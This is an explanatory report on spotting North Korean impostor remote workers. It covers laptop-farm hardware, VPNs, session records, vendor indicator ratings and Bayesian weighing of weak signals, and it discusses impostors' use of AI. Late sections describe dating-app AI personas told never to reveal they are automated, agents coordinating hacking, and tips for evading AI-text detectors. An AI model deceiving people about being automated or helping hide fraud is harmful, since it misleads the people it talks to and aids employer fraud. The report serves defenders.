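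DTEX counts Zoom, Teams and Webex as remote-access tools too, because they let one participant control another's screen. Two or three such programs on a laptop are normal, so DTEX looks for four or more. It found that operatives often ran several at once, apparently so that more than one person could use the laptop. A help-desk worker, or a consultant who joins meetings in each client's preferred program, could also have four for legitimate reasons.

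An employer can avoid some of this guesswork by blocking every remote-control program except its own, which barely affects most honest employees. But the block won't stop a KVM-over-IP device, and few companies could extend it to video-meeting software.

These checks also depend on the employer owning the laptop. The three operatives in the second ANY.RUN experiment never received one. They reached their virtual desktops from rented servers, so no laptop could hold traces of a KVM device. Employers who let people work on their own computers have even less to examine. Recorded Future found operators using Google Translate to write excuses for continuing to use their personal devices.

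### Network addresses

A laptop in a laptop farm usually has a plausible internet address. If the worker controls the laptop through a KVM-over-IP device, he connects from abroad to that device, which has its own internet link, so the laptop has no record of the connection. A foreign or VPN address is more likely to appear when the worker signs in to email or another cloud service from his own computer, or connects to remote-access software on the laptop.

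Investigators mention Astrill more often than any other VPN. Nisos and Recorded Future found it, as did Eldritch and García in both experiments. Recorded Future says Astrill advertises that it can get past China's internet censorship, which makes it useful to honest people in China too. Eldritch and García advise employers to block it outright. That might cause few problems in a company with no staff or contractors in China, but impostors can switch to another VPN. VPNCentral's *North Korean fake IT worker scheme keeps growing* reports that the security firm Team Cymru also found Mullvad and Proton VPN prominent in the impostors' traffic. Both are ordinary consumer services, so an alert for all their customers would mostly flag people who care about privacy.

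Microsoft also looks for "impossible travel", meaning two sign-ins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time. It most often sees this between a Western country and China or Russia. Someone who turns on a VPN between two sign-ins triggers the same alert. The location data can also be wrong. In the first ANY.RUN experiment, one database placed the operative's Astrill address in the United Kingdom, while most others placed it in the United States. Microsoft treats these alerts as weak signals. Its software combines them to pick out suspicious accounts, and an analyst reviews each account before Microsoft warns the customer.

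Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) helps explain how workers manage with smaller laptop farms. It describes operatives who used Tailscale, a service that links computers in different places into one private network, to reach devices in separate American homes, where each employer sees only one laptop on one home connection.

### Working hours and long sessions

An operative in China must either work through the night to keep New York office hours or work by day while American colleagues are asleep. Microsoft advises employers to look for steady activity outside normal hours, and Huntress suggests comparing each employee's activity with their usual pattern and local time. The comparison is not always conclusive. In Huntress's February case, activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9am in North Korea but also falls within business hours in China and Australia. Parents who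 resume work after their children's bedtime also work unusual hours.

Subcontracting makes working hours a weaker sign of an impostor. A programmer in Nigeria can cover a New York working day by working from mid-afternoon to late evening, so the employer sees a normal schedule.

Session length is a more distinctive sign. DTEX found that known North Korean workers stayed logged in for 1 to 23 days at a time. If the session locks, the worker often has to contact the person who keeps the laptop, and each contact adds some risk of discovery. Some workers install a program that keeps the screen from locking, and an open video call has the same effect.

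Many honest people never log out, so DTEX also looks at how much work gets done. In its example, the activity was erratic, and DTEX judged it too much for one person to have done. Several operatives taking turns would explain that. But AI coding agents can now work for hours without supervision, so an employee who leaves one running overnight could produce a similar record. The employer should check whether an agent was running before concluding that several people share the account.

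### Browsing and contact with colleagues

Browser history is among the most detailed of these records and also reveals a lot about a worker's private life. In both ANY.RUN experiments, operatives first checked the machine's hardware and then looked up where it appeared to be. One typed "where is my location" into Google. An operative who has to appear to be in Texas has reason to check this, but people also look up their internet address when a connection fails or when they want to confirm that their VPN works.

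In each experiment, one of the operatives carelessly signed in to his own Chrome account and turned on sync, which copied his settings and extensions onto the machine. The extensions included tools that fill in job applications and supply live answers during interviews. On a new employee's laptop, these would show that the person was still applying for jobs, though some honest employees do that too.

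Lists of suspicious websites go out of date quickly. Between the two experiments, the operatives stopped generating their login codes with browser tools and began sharing the codes through the website 2fa.cn.

DTEX looks for one person signing in to websites under several names. Its software can raise an alert at three names, and DTEX often saw more than four in North Korean cases. It also looks for unusual numbers of new bank or cryptocurrency accounts, which in practice often means more than five in under 60 days. Operatives open these accounts from the employer's laptop because banks trust its American location. An honest employee might sign in under several names because of a married name, a pen name and access to a partner's account, but would rarely open six bank accounts in two months.

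A browsing history with few local searches can also look suspicious. DTEX noticed that operatives seldom searched for local news, shops or directions. However, employees who do their personal browsing on their phones, as many employers ask them to, also leave few such searches on their work devices.

Having little contact with colleagues is a less technical sign, and a manager may notice it before the security team does. DTEX describes workers who completed many tasks but sent unusually few emails and messages for someone new. It thinks they were avoiding calls and written mistakes that could expose them. Shy people, people working in a second language and new employees who haven't been made welcome may behave the same way.

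Operators can also easily remove this sign by hiring someone sociable. Fortune (2025) interviewed a man called Raney, whose recruiters promised to do essentially all the work but wanted him to attend the video meetings and daily stand-ups and lend them an identity that would pass a background check. Recorded Future found that operators themselves are now more willing to appear on camera.

### Huntress's two August 2026 cases

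One laptop from a financial-services company shows how investigators can combine these records. Huntress began investigating in August 2026, after another security vendor warned the company that a new employee might be North Korean. The laptop did not yet have Huntress's software, which was installed about a week after the suspicious hardware first appeared, but Windows had kept enough records for Huntress to reconstruct the earlier events. Times are in UTC.

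| Date and time | What happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | The company's IT supplier set up the laptop and tested the account | Routine |
| 27 July | The account received its first login emails and signed in to several cloud services | Routine for a new employee |
| 31 July, 04:16 | The laptop joined a GL.iNet travel router | A trip or a hotel stay |
| 31 July, 16:51 | The laptop joined a home wireless network called "Pickle_Rick" | Working from home |
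| 31 July, 20:14 | The user reset the password, then searched for the Windows group policy editor, which changes system settings | A forgotten password and some curiosity about settings |
| 31 July, 21:10 | Someone connected a USB serial adapter, used to configure other hardware | An electronics hobby |
| 31 July, 21:12 | Someone connected a PiKVM V4 Mini | Hard to find on a new work laptop |
| 31 July, 21:26 | The laptop moved to a wired connection and never used wireless again | A preference for a steady connection |
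| 31 July, 21:49 to 22:00 | The user tested the sound, the PiKVM's audio device appeared, and the user looked for microphone tests | The tests suit anyone preparing for a call; the audio device does not |
| 31 July, 22:38 | The user typed a personal Gmail address into a web form | Very common |
| 3 August, 12:03 | The user looked up the laptop's public internet address minutes before a Zoom meeting | Checking a connection or a VPN |
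| 3 August, 21:26 to 21:29 | An unknown person uploaded a picture to a file-sharing site, and the user downloaded it | Common, except that the picture was an altered portrait of a stranger |
| 4 August, 22:36 | Someone connected a Guermok capture card, which the laptop recognised as a webcam | Using a better camera for calls |

Most of these events are not suspicious on their own. The PiKVM is much harder to explain, especially because it appeared less than five hours after the laptop reached the home network. The travel router is ambiguous. Huntress thinks someone may have used it to keep the laptop online while moving it to a second location, because the laptop seemed to have reached its destination four days earlier. But the only evidence of that arrival is account activity, and a new employee could have signed in to cloud services from another computer.

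Together, the PiKVM and the capture card could let someone far away operate the laptop and appear in meetings on it. Huntress does not regard the capture card without the PiKVM as evidence of North Korean involvement.

An alert triggered by the PiKVM's name could have gone off on 31 July, three days before the Zoom meeting. An alert triggered by the router's brand, GL.iNet, would have been less useful because many travellers carry its routers, although the company also makes KVM-over-IP devices and the FBI names the brand among the hardware these workers use.

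Huntress told the company that the employee's identity was questionable, and the company said its own experience supported this. The employee had refused to show the room and been reluctant to appear on camera. This behavior would have proved little without the technical evidence.

Huntress then searched its other customers' records for PiKVM and Guermok devices and found a second suspected impostor, a sales and marketing employee who had started 13 days earlier. This was the employee whose identity documents combined a real person's details with a different face. Nobody at the employee's company had reported anything suspicious. The search worked because Huntress could check many companies for hardware it had just found to be important in one investigation.

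The activity on the second laptop was harder to explain innocently. The user had posted the links and passwords for weekly Zoom meetings on Codeshare, a public website for sharing code, so anyone who knew where to look could join. The browser held traces of VDO.Ninja, a free service for sending live video, which Huntress believes was transmitting the laptop's screen. It also had extensions for translating English, practising pronunciation and recording browser tabs. An honest employee might use these extensions to learn English or take meeting notes, but would have little reason to publish the passwords to a company's meetings.

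Huntress does not report how many of the laptops the search found belonged to honest people, so the search's precision is unknown. The search would also miss anyone who had renamed the devices or worked only through software.

### How DTEX rates the signs

DTEX has gone further than most by rating its indicators for recall and precision. The table lists the ratings from its advisory, with the strongest indicators first.

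| Indicator | What DTEX looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM-over-IP hardware | A device such as TinyPilot, especially when someone first plugs it in | High | High |
| Very long hours with heavy activity | Sessions of 1 to 23 days and more work than one person could do | High | High |
| New-joiner status | Any of the other indicators in a recent hire | High | High |
| Several identities | Web logins under three or more names | High | Moderate |
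| Many remote-access tools | Four or more on one machine | High | Moderate |
| Little contact with colleagues | A lot of work at odd hours but few emails or messages | High | Moderate |
| Extra video software in calls | Streaming programs such as OBS or ManyCam running with a meeting | Moderate | High |
| Programs that stop the screen locking | Installers as well as use | Moderate | Moderate |
| New bank or cryptocurrency accounts | Often more than five in under 60 days | Moderate | Moderate |
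| Performance complaints | Poor communication, no camera, little part in meetings | Moderate | Low |
| Disabled network security tools | Someone switching off the company's secure connection software | Low | High |
| Passwords in text files | Files on the desktop that make it easy to hand over work | Low | Moderate |
| Access to other organisations | Unapproved use of another company's virtual desktops | Low | Moderate |
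| Data leaving through file-sharing tools | Unusual collection or transfer of files | Low | Low |

These ratings come from DTEX, a vendor whose software looks for the same indicators, and it gives no rates to support them. "High" precision means that an indicator will "mostly detect true positives", which could mean that 60% of alerts are correct or that 95% are. An employer cannot use this rating to calculate how many honest workers an indicator would flag.

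DTEX assigned the ratings after completing its investigations, so they describe impostors who had already been caught. If investigators found most of them through KVM hardware, that indicator's recall would look high, even though impostors who avoided the hardware might never have been counted. Precision also depends on the group being searched, so an indicator that works well among suspected cases will produce a larger share of false alarms in a company with almost no impostors.

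The table's ratings for new-joiner status are easy to misread. Every impostor is a new employee at some point, so high recall is unsurprising, but nearly all new employees are honest. DTEX's high precision rating therefore only makes sense if new-joiner status is combined with another indicator, as DTEX recommends. Combining them is also practical, because a new employee's strange hardware is worth asking about before that employee has much access.

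The advisory may also be out of date. SecuriTricks' *Inside the DPRK* (2025) lists it under 15 May 2025, more than a year before the FBI described the greater use of subcontractors. DTEX warned that the ratings could change as workers changed their behaviour, and that they might switch from TinyPilot to PiKVM. Huntress found PiKVM in August 2026, so an employer searching only for TinyPilot would have missed it.

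### Amazon's delayed keystrokes

Amazon found one worker through the delay in his keystrokes, a sign that doesn't depend on the name of a device. According to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, Amazon had outsourced an administrator's job to a staffing agency, which believed it had hired someone in Arizona. Security software on the laptop raised an alarm because keystrokes were taking 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers, when the company expected a few dozen. Amazon watched the worker for several days, obtained the job application and removed him. The laptop was in a woman's home, and the sentence and number of victim companies that heise reports for her match those in Christina Chapman's case.

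Distance causes a delay that no worker can remove. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a keystroke sent 10,000 kilometres takes at least 50 milliseconds to arrive, and the updated screen image takes at least another 50 to return. Real connections take longer because cables do not run straight and equipment along the way adds delays.

Heise does not say how Amazon measured the delay. A keystroke typed in China reaches the Arizona laptop late, but it should then travel from the laptop to Amazon as quickly as one typed in Arizona. The laptop has no direct record of when the distant person pressed the key, so Amazon's software must have used some other timing, perhaps from a remote-control connection. Another employer therefore cannot set an alarm at 110 milliseconds and expect the same result.

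Honest employees may also have this much delay if they use satellite internet, a busy home network, a VPN or a permitted remote-desktop connection to an office computer. But an American facilitator who does the typing himself adds no long-distance delay.

Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said the company would not have found the worker if it had not been looking for North Koreans (Underhill, 2025, *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*). Few employers look as hard as Amazon does. *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025) reports that the company had blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get jobs and also watches for suspicious computer use after hiring. Its success in this case shows that timing can expose a remote worker, but we can't calculate recall or a false positive rate from one success.

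### Data that leaves through the screen

The FBI warns that North Korean IT workers "almost always exfiltrate data", but DTEX found no obvious signs of data theft particular to these workers, and rated its data-theft indicator low on both recall and precision. It saw them bringing files in and setting up sharing tools to do their work.

Both can be right. The FBI says that most of the workers have to record their screens to document their daily work. They do this on their own devices, which may be several connections away from the employer's laptop. Anyone who controls a laptop remotely receives a continuous picture of its screen and can save that picture without copying a file or plugging in a memory stick. Security software on the laptop finds nothing unusual because the recording happens on another device. DTEX acknowledges that it could not rule out this kind of recording.

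Evidence from the workers' side supports the FBI's explanation. Recorded Future found that the operators it followed recorded all their video calls, including one employer's internal meetings. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* describes timesheets that workers used to track their job applications and their progress at work. An employer would not find these documents on its own laptop.

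Recording a screen to satisfy a supervisor is different from deliberately stealing trade secrets, but the employer loses control of the material either way. The loss depends on what appeared on the screen. A recording can easily capture a password, a design document or a few hundred lines of code, but copying a database of millions of customers this way would be impractical. After discovering an impostor, the employer can use its access logs to list the documents the account opened and assume that someone recorded them. Data may have left the company even if the logs show no large downloads. Least privilege is a more reliable protection because it limits what the account can open and therefore what the worker can record.

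### When other people do the work

The signs an employer can find depend on how the impostors divide the work. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes a group of 22 operatives who each managed one to four false identities. Between December 2024 and September 2025, they sent at least 166,893 applications and received at least 76 job offers. Nisos found that they did the work in at least three ways once hired.

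Some operatives attended the meetings and did the work themselves. Doing so can produce most of the signs described above, because one person has to hide his location, work several jobs and talk to colleagues in a language he may not speak well.

Others worked from abroad and had an American attend the meetings, probably for an equal share of the salary. Colleagues then meet someone who speaks naturally and turns up on time, so talking to that person reveals little. The laptop may still have a KVM-over-IP device attached or a remote-access program installed, and the American may struggle to explain the work.

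Operatives could also attend the meetings and pay a freelancer, whom they called a "bidder", to do the work. If the freelancer logs in to the laptop, the employer may see several remote-access programs or unusually long sessions. If the freelancer only sends finished work to the operative, the employer has no extra login to find.

A facilitator can also do the job himself. The recruiter who contacted developers before the first ANY.RUN experiment let them choose between working on the project and only attending the daily meetings. A developer who chose the project could work from home on the company's laptop during normal hours, with no remote access or delayed keystrokes. If he also lent his own identity, the device records would look the same as an honest employee's. The fraud would be in who arranged the job and who took part of the salary.

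An operative who secretly uses a freelancer may paste the freelancer's code onto the laptop in finished blocks. An employee who uses a chatbot leaves much the same trace, so the employer has to examine the work itself to learn more.

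## Judging whether undisclosed AI is producing the work

Even if an employer can show that a chatbot wrote a piece of work, that doesn't establish who the employee is, because impostor workers and honest staff use the same AI tools, often for the same tasks.

### What impostor workers use AI for

AI developers have the most detailed evidence, because they can see what people type into their products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how accounts linked to North Korean workers used Claude, the company's AI model. Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of the activity, general programming and scripting 26%, interview preparation 10%, and backend development (the servers and databases behind a site) 3%. About 80% of the use was consistent with holding a job.

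These categories are rough. The three kinds of programming add up to 90%, so some of the code was probably for portfolios or applicants' tests. No category covers email or chat, although Anthropic describes workers relying on Claude for both. Its simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook, what a smiley means, and what a colleague meant by "our first picnic of the season".

Microsoft published a similar account in March 2026, describing workers who use AI to get hired, stay hired and misuse their access. To get hired, they asked chatbots for lists of names from a particular country and for plausible email address formats, and used voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once employed, they used AI to translate messages, answer technical questions, write snippets of code and keep the same tone across email, chat and documents. Microsoft's evidence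 on misused access is less specific, because it describes attackers in general using AI to find valuable files and summarise stolen data, and doesn't show how often impostor workers do so.

AI also helps these workers hold several jobs at once, according to *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), which is based on research by the identity company Okta into the online services they use. The FBI warned in July 2025 that American facilitators help them buy access to AI models, so to an AI developer they may look like ordinary American customers.

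### Whether they could do the job without AI

Anthropic concluded that the workers depended completely on AI in technical roles. They did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed interviews and satisfied their employers. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic argues that AI has removed that limit.

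Official descriptions of the workforce are different. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, which eleven governments issued in July 2026, says that the workers "often possess high-level skills". In October the FBI said that North Korea devotes "nationwide technical talent" to the scheme.

Some of the workers also seem to have done their jobs before chatbots could help them much. The alleged thefts in the Georgia case, one of which involved altering smart contracts, came months before ChatGPT's release. GitLab, which hosts software projects, found records in which the manager of one North Korean cell tracked its proceeds from 2022 to 2025.

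Anthropic's sample could easily exaggerate how much these workers depended on Claude. The company started with accounts that public reports had linked to the scheme and found more by sharing information with other companies. A struggling programmer might contribute thousands of prompts to the sample, compared with few or none from a skilled programmer who seldom opened Claude. The percentages also don't show how many workers were dependent, because they are shares of activity and several people may have shared an account.

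A person's prompts are weak evidence of what they could have done alone. One of the simulated prompts asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed. A beginner might ask that, and so might an experienced Python programmer in the first week of a new project. The questions about Outlook and picnics could come from an excellent programmer who has never worked in a Western office.

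The most likely explanation is that the scheme's workers vary in skill. AI lets the scheme employ weaker programmers than before and lets stronger ones take on more jobs. An employer therefore cannot judge whether an employee is genuine by the quality of their work.

### Why AI use is a poor sign of fraud

Microsoft notes that many employees use AI the same way these workers do, with prompts such as "help me respond to this email". The impostor uses the reply to support a false identity, but you can't tell that from the reply alone.

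Suppose a company has 1,000 remote workers, one of them an impostor who uses AI, and half of the honest workers use AI too. A perfect test for AI use would flag about 500 people, including the impostor. As a test for impostors, it would have 100% recall and about 0.2% precision. Real tests are worse because they also flag people who have not used AI.

Leaked data and unchecked code still matter, but an employer can investigate them without suspecting the employee of being someone else.

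### AI text detectors

Developers train most text detectors on large collections of human and AI writing. The detector then scores a new text using patterns that distinguish the two. Some detectors also measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, since language models tend to produce likely words.

People writing in a second language may also choose common words and familiar phrases. In 2023 a Stanford team found that the detectors it tested wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers. Detectors and language models have both changed since, so that figure is not a reliable error rate for current products. But the reason for the errors remains, so an employer should ask a supplier for recent results on second-language writers.

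The supplier's test material also has to resemble the writing the employer wants to check. A good result on long essays is weak evidence that a detector will work on chat messages, which may be too short to judge, or on incident reports, which follow a template whoever writes them. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written messages will flag an employee who writes 20 a day about once a week.

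Text written partly by a person and partly by AI is even harder to judge. An engineer might investigate a fault, draft her findings in imperfect English and ask a chatbot to correct the language. A detector may correctly label the wording as AI-written even though the engineer did the work. A percentage score doesn't solve this, because "60% AI" could mean that a chatbot wrote six paragraphs out of ten or that it lightly edited all of them. Before using a detector on such texts, an employer would need to know how often it flags human work that AI has only corrected.

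Someone who wants to avoid detection can ask the chatbot to write differently. In one of Anthropic's simulated prompts, the user asks for a career summary in simple English words and tells Claude to avoid "AI terms and verbs". An honest employee who has never thought about detectors is less likely to take that precaution. A detector's score is therefore too weak to justify disciplining someone. At most, it could prompt a manager to read the work more closely, which the manager could do without the detector.

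### Code style

Code written with AI help can show recognisable signs of it. In a piece of North Korean malware, Microsoft found green ticks and red crosses marking success and failure, along with chatty comments such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Microsoft also lists as signs long names that restate the obvious, unnecessary layers of structure, and several names for the same thing.

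Microsoft lists these as traits for defenders to look for and gives no error rates. Its examples are malware, where an analyst may want to know how an attacker built a program. Workplace code is different because colleagues may be using AI assistants with the company's approval, and their code will contain the same ticks and comments. Some human programmers also like long names, and some companies require them. Anyone who wants to hide the traits can delete the emojis and ask the assistant to follow the project's existing style.

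Reviewers can still object to needless layers and inconsistent names, which make code harder to maintain. They can ask the programmer to fix them without first deciding whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

### Comparing a worker's writing over time

Another method compares new writing with earlier samples from the same person. Software can measure features such as sentence length, punctuation and the use of small words like "although" and "upon", which writers tend to choose without thinking. A sudden change may mean that somebody else, or an AI system, has started doing the person's writing.

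The comparison needs an early sample that the employee certainly wrote. A cover letter is unreliable because the applicant may have used a chatbot or hired someone to write it. Messages from the first months of work are also unreliable if an impostor was already using AI. Microsoft found workers using it to keep their tone consistent. Several people can sound like one person if the same chatbot rewrites all their messages. An honest employee's writing will also change suddenly when they start using an AI assistant.

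A more specific check is to compare the employee's behavior at different times of day. The governments behind the alert warn that these workers often operate in teams, so the person an employer deals with may change during the day. If the employee remembers a conversation every morning but not in the afternoon, that is more informative than a change in punctuation, and a manager can notice it without special software. Tiredness or part-time interpreters could explain some cases, so the manager should ask what happened.

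People also write differently in quick chats and finished documents. Someone whose chat messages are clumsy but whose reports are fluent may be relying heavily on AI, but an honest second-language writer is likely to use AI in the same way.

### Typing and editing records

A document's version history can show whether the text grew sentence by sentence or appeared all at once. Code repositories keep a similar history of saved changes, and some monitoring software records typing and pasting in more detail. If an employee says they wrote a report over three days, false starts, corrections and comments from those days would support the claim.

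The absence of such a history is much weaker evidence. Employees draft in other programs, dictate, reuse their own notes or tidy up their code before saving it to the shared repository. An approved coding assistant may insert a hundred lines at a time. But someone who retypes a chatbot's answer will leave a record of typing, though probably with fewer revisions than a person writing from scratch.

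Simple activity records are easier to fake. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes suspected impostors who asked ChatGPT to help write tools that move the mouse automatically or keep a computer awake. An employer that measures mouse movement may reward someone who uses such a tool and question an honest employee who was reading.

Most office software already keeps version histories, and employees can use them to defend themselves. Recording every keystroke is far more intrusive because it can capture passwords and private messages, and the law may restrict it. The evidence is too ambiguous to justify starting to record keystrokes just to look for AI use.

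### Interviews and live tasks

AI can help people while they work, which weakens the advantage that watching them should have over examining the finished product. OpenAI found suspected impostors using ChatGPT to complete coding assignments and answer interview questions in real time, based on résumés they had uploaded. OpenAI could not establish the users' nationality or whether their applications succeeded.

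*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Nisos staff interviewed a suspected North Korean applicant before sending him the company's prepared laptop. His eyes moved across the screen as if he were reading, and the staff concluded that an AI tool was supplying his answers. They then asked how a recent hurricane, which they had made up, had affected his home in Florida, and he reported minor rain and wind.

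The hurricane question was much better evidence than the eye movements. Many honest applicants read from notes, look at a second screen or avoid eye contact, but somebody who lived in the town would know there had been no hurricane. An applicant might still mishear, think of an ordinary storm or be too polite to correct the interviewer, so the interviewer should follow one wrong answer with another question. The trick will stop working if many interviewers use it, because an AI tool with access to weather reports can check whether there was a hurricane. The question tests whether the applicant lives where he claims, and is only weak evidence of who writes his code.

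Mascellino reports that the same applicant's résumé listed tools that did not exist when he had supposedly used them, which gives recruiters another useful check. Some honest people make this mistake when they update an old job description with newer product names, so a recruiter can ask what they used at the time.

Unannounced live tasks, such as changing code during a video call, make it harder to arrange help in advance, but an employee can still consult a chatbot on the spot. They also disadvantage people who are anxious, need an interpreter or use assistive software. In a fairer version, the manager tells all staff that such sessions are part of the job, lets them use any AI tools the job allows, and changes the requirements halfway through. The manager can then see whether the employee understands the problem, notices the AI's mistakes and can redirect it.

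If unaided ability matters for the job, the employer should test it in person and explain why. Someone who will use an AI assistant every day may fail a test without it and still do the job well.

### Asking the worker to explain past decisions

The most useful test for undisclosed AI is to ask employees to explain their own recent work, which managers can also do to check for a facilitator. A chatbot can easily answer general programming questions, so the manager should ask questions whose answers depend on the team's circumstances, such as why the employee rejected a colleague's suggestion, what went wrong in the first version, or what would break if a customer changed its data format.

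The conversation should be spoken, because a good written answer may come from the same AI system as the code. Anthropic found workers using Claude to respond to code reviews and write technical explanations. Follow-up questions are harder to answer through a chatbot, particularly if each one depends on the previous answer.

One poor explanation proves little, just as when checking for a facilitator. Honest employees are less likely to fail because they forgot something if they can look at the code and are asked about work from the past fortnight.

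No error rate is available for this method, and any rate would vary with the manager's questions. The method's advantage is that a failure matters whatever the cause. If the person responsible for a payment system can't explain how it works, the employer has a problem to fix even if that person is genuine. The method also needs no private data and takes only about an hour of two people's time.

### Could an AI agent hold the job alone?

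In the job-fraud cases that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic describe above, people run the false identities and use AI as a tool. To hold a job alone, an agent would have to pass the hiring checks, do the work, deal with colleagues and receive the pay. Investigators have documented AI doing several of these things separately.

| Part of the job | What investigators have documented | What an agent would still need |
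|---|---|---|
| Inventing a person and applying | GitLab found an automated pipeline behind at least 135 personas; OpenAI saw attempts to mass-produce tailored résumés | Documents that survive checking |
| Interview | Applicants reading out AI answers | A convincing face and voice, or a stand-in |
| Technical work | Impostors producing much of their code with Claude | Access to the employer's systems and a way to learn what colleagues want |
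| Written conversation | AI personas chatting with strangers for weeks without disclosure | A consistent memory of the job |
| Laptop, bank account and in-person checks | Human facilitators | A person |

The evidence on conversation comes from a different kind of fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio whose dating apps used Claude to pose as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 per persona. The personas had instructions never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.

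The dating-app studio still hired gig workers for about a quarter of its profiles. They handled live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem authentic. An impostor agent would have the same difficulty seeming authentic at work, where colleagues expect more than dating-app users do. They expect a new employee to remember last week's meeting and to have fixed the fault they discussed. Face swaps still require a human operator.

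Microsoft said in March 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, mainly because the agents were unreliable and hard to operate. That assessment is already becoming outdated, since most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September relied on AI to carry out or coordinate the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A weapons group in Yemen managed several copies of Claude like a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. These cases show that one person can delegate sustained technical work to several agents, but not how common this is, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases.

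A person could therefore attend the meetings while agents do nearly all the work. An impostor could use agents this way instead of a paid freelancer, and a genuine employee could use them too. Short freelance jobs are easier still if the client communicates only in writing. The agent would need a verified account and somewhere to receive the money, and workers in the North Korean scheme already rent accounts from other people.

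An agent doing this with no human help is a more distant possibility, at least with employers that meet new staff in person. A high score on a test of remote-work tasks can show that an agent completes the assignments it receives, but not that it could do this alone, because the test doesn't require it to collect a laptop, explain an absence or open a bank account.

### What a disclosure rule should require

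An employer can't reasonably accuse employees of hiding AI use if nobody has told them what to disclose. A rule to "disclose all use of AI" is too broad, because spelling checkers, search engines and meeting software now include AI. People would either report everything or decide that the rule isn't meant literally.

A workable rule depends on how much the AI did and what could go wrong.

| What the worker does | Reasonable requirement |
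|---|---|
| Corrects spelling, translates a message or uses an accessibility tool | Use an approved tool; no disclosure |
| Accepts a few lines of suggested code or gets help with a routine email | Check the result; no disclosure |
| Delivers a document or code change that AI mostly produced | Add a short note saying what the AI did and what the worker checked |
| Lets an agent act through a work account | Get permission first |
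| Lets another person do any of the work or use the account | Get permission first, whether or not AI is involved |
| Takes an interview or test | Follow the limits that the employer stated beforehand |

The fifth requirement is the most relevant to impostors. An employer that forbids secret subcontracting can act when it discovers that a worker has used a freelancer, without proving where the code came from. Contracts with staffing agencies need the same requirement, since otherwise the agency may allow what its client forbids.

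The rule should also list the data that nobody may put into an AI tool. It should make workers responsible for their work, however they produce it. For code, the note can go in the description programmers already write when they submit a change. Asking workers for every prompt would create a lot of paperwork and discourage them from asking beginner's questions. The prompts could also reveal private matters, such as a disability or difficulty with English.

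Disclosure has to be safe, because employees will stop admitting they use AI if a manager gives lower ratings to everyone who does. A new rule should apply only to future work, with a period in which people can mention existing habits without punishment. An employer should call someone deceptive only if they knew the rule, understood the question and deliberately gave a false answer. If someone forgets to note AI use on one code change, a reminder is usually enough.

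An impostor can tick the disclosure box as easily as anyone else, so the rule won't identify many impostors. But it gives honest employees less reason to hide their use of AI. If they disclose it, persistent lying about who or what does the work becomes more unusual and more worth investigating.

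## Combining weak indicators without accusing honest workers

Almost every sign of an impostor has an innocent explanation, so an employer has to decide which signs, and how many, justify acting. The FBI's October 2026 warning says that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean worker, because these workers behave in varied ways and much of what they do looks like ordinary remote work. Several signs that mean little separately can together justify closer scrutiny. The FBI recommends "identity in depth", a name adapted from the security practice of layering defences. It advises companies to combine such signs with access controls and repeated identity checks throughout employment, and to weigh probabilities instead of relying on rules that are easy to bypass.

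The FBI also advises companies to calibrate their alerts, review each case properly and adjust their methods as results come in, because aggressive measures carry "unusually high risks" of false positives. It doesn't say how many signs are enough, which depends on how rare impostors are and on whether the signs tend to occur together in honest people.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 10,000 remote workers, 5 of whom are impostors, and one sign of an impostor has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The sign flags 4 impostors and about 100 honest workers. Its precision is about 4%, so a flagged worker is about 96% likely to be honest. A manager who hears that only 1% of honest workers show the sign may wrongly think a flagged worker is almost certainly an impostor.

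A second sign has the same rates as the first and is independent of it, so honest workers who show one sign are no more likely than other honest workers to show the other, and the same is true of impostors. If the company flags only workers who show both signs, it flags about three impostors and one honest worker. Precision rises to about 76%, but recall falls from 80% to 64%.

In practice, the signs are rarely independent. If a third of the honest workers flagged by the first sign also show the second, precision is only about 9%.

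| Who and what the company checks | Impostors flagged | Honest workers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 workers, one sign | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| All 10,000 workers, two independent signs | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |
| All 10,000 workers, two signs that overlap in honest people | 3.2 | 33 | 9% |
| 500 new joiners, including 4 of the impostors, one sign | 3.2 | 5 | 39% |

The fractions are averages over many such companies. A worker who shows one sign is far more likely to be an impostor if they are a new joiner, because 0.8% of new joiners are impostors, compared with 0.05% of the whole workforce. Among the other 9,500 workers, who include only one impostor, the same sign has a precision below 1%.

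### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same results and makes it easier to add evidence one piece at a time. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often impostors show the sign than honest workers do. In the example, the odds that a randomly chosen worker is an impostor start at 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. The first sign has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 1%, or 80, which brings the odds to about 1 to 25. A second, independent sign with the same ratio multiplies the odds by 80 again, to about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% probability.

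If the signs are not independent, the employer has to calculate the second likelihood ratio from people who already show the first sign. A third of the honest workers in that group also show the second sign, so its ratio is 80% ÷ 33%, or 2.4, and the odds rise only to about 1 to 10. An employer that multiplied by 80 anyway would estimate a 76% probability that the worker is an impostor, when the correct figure is 9%.

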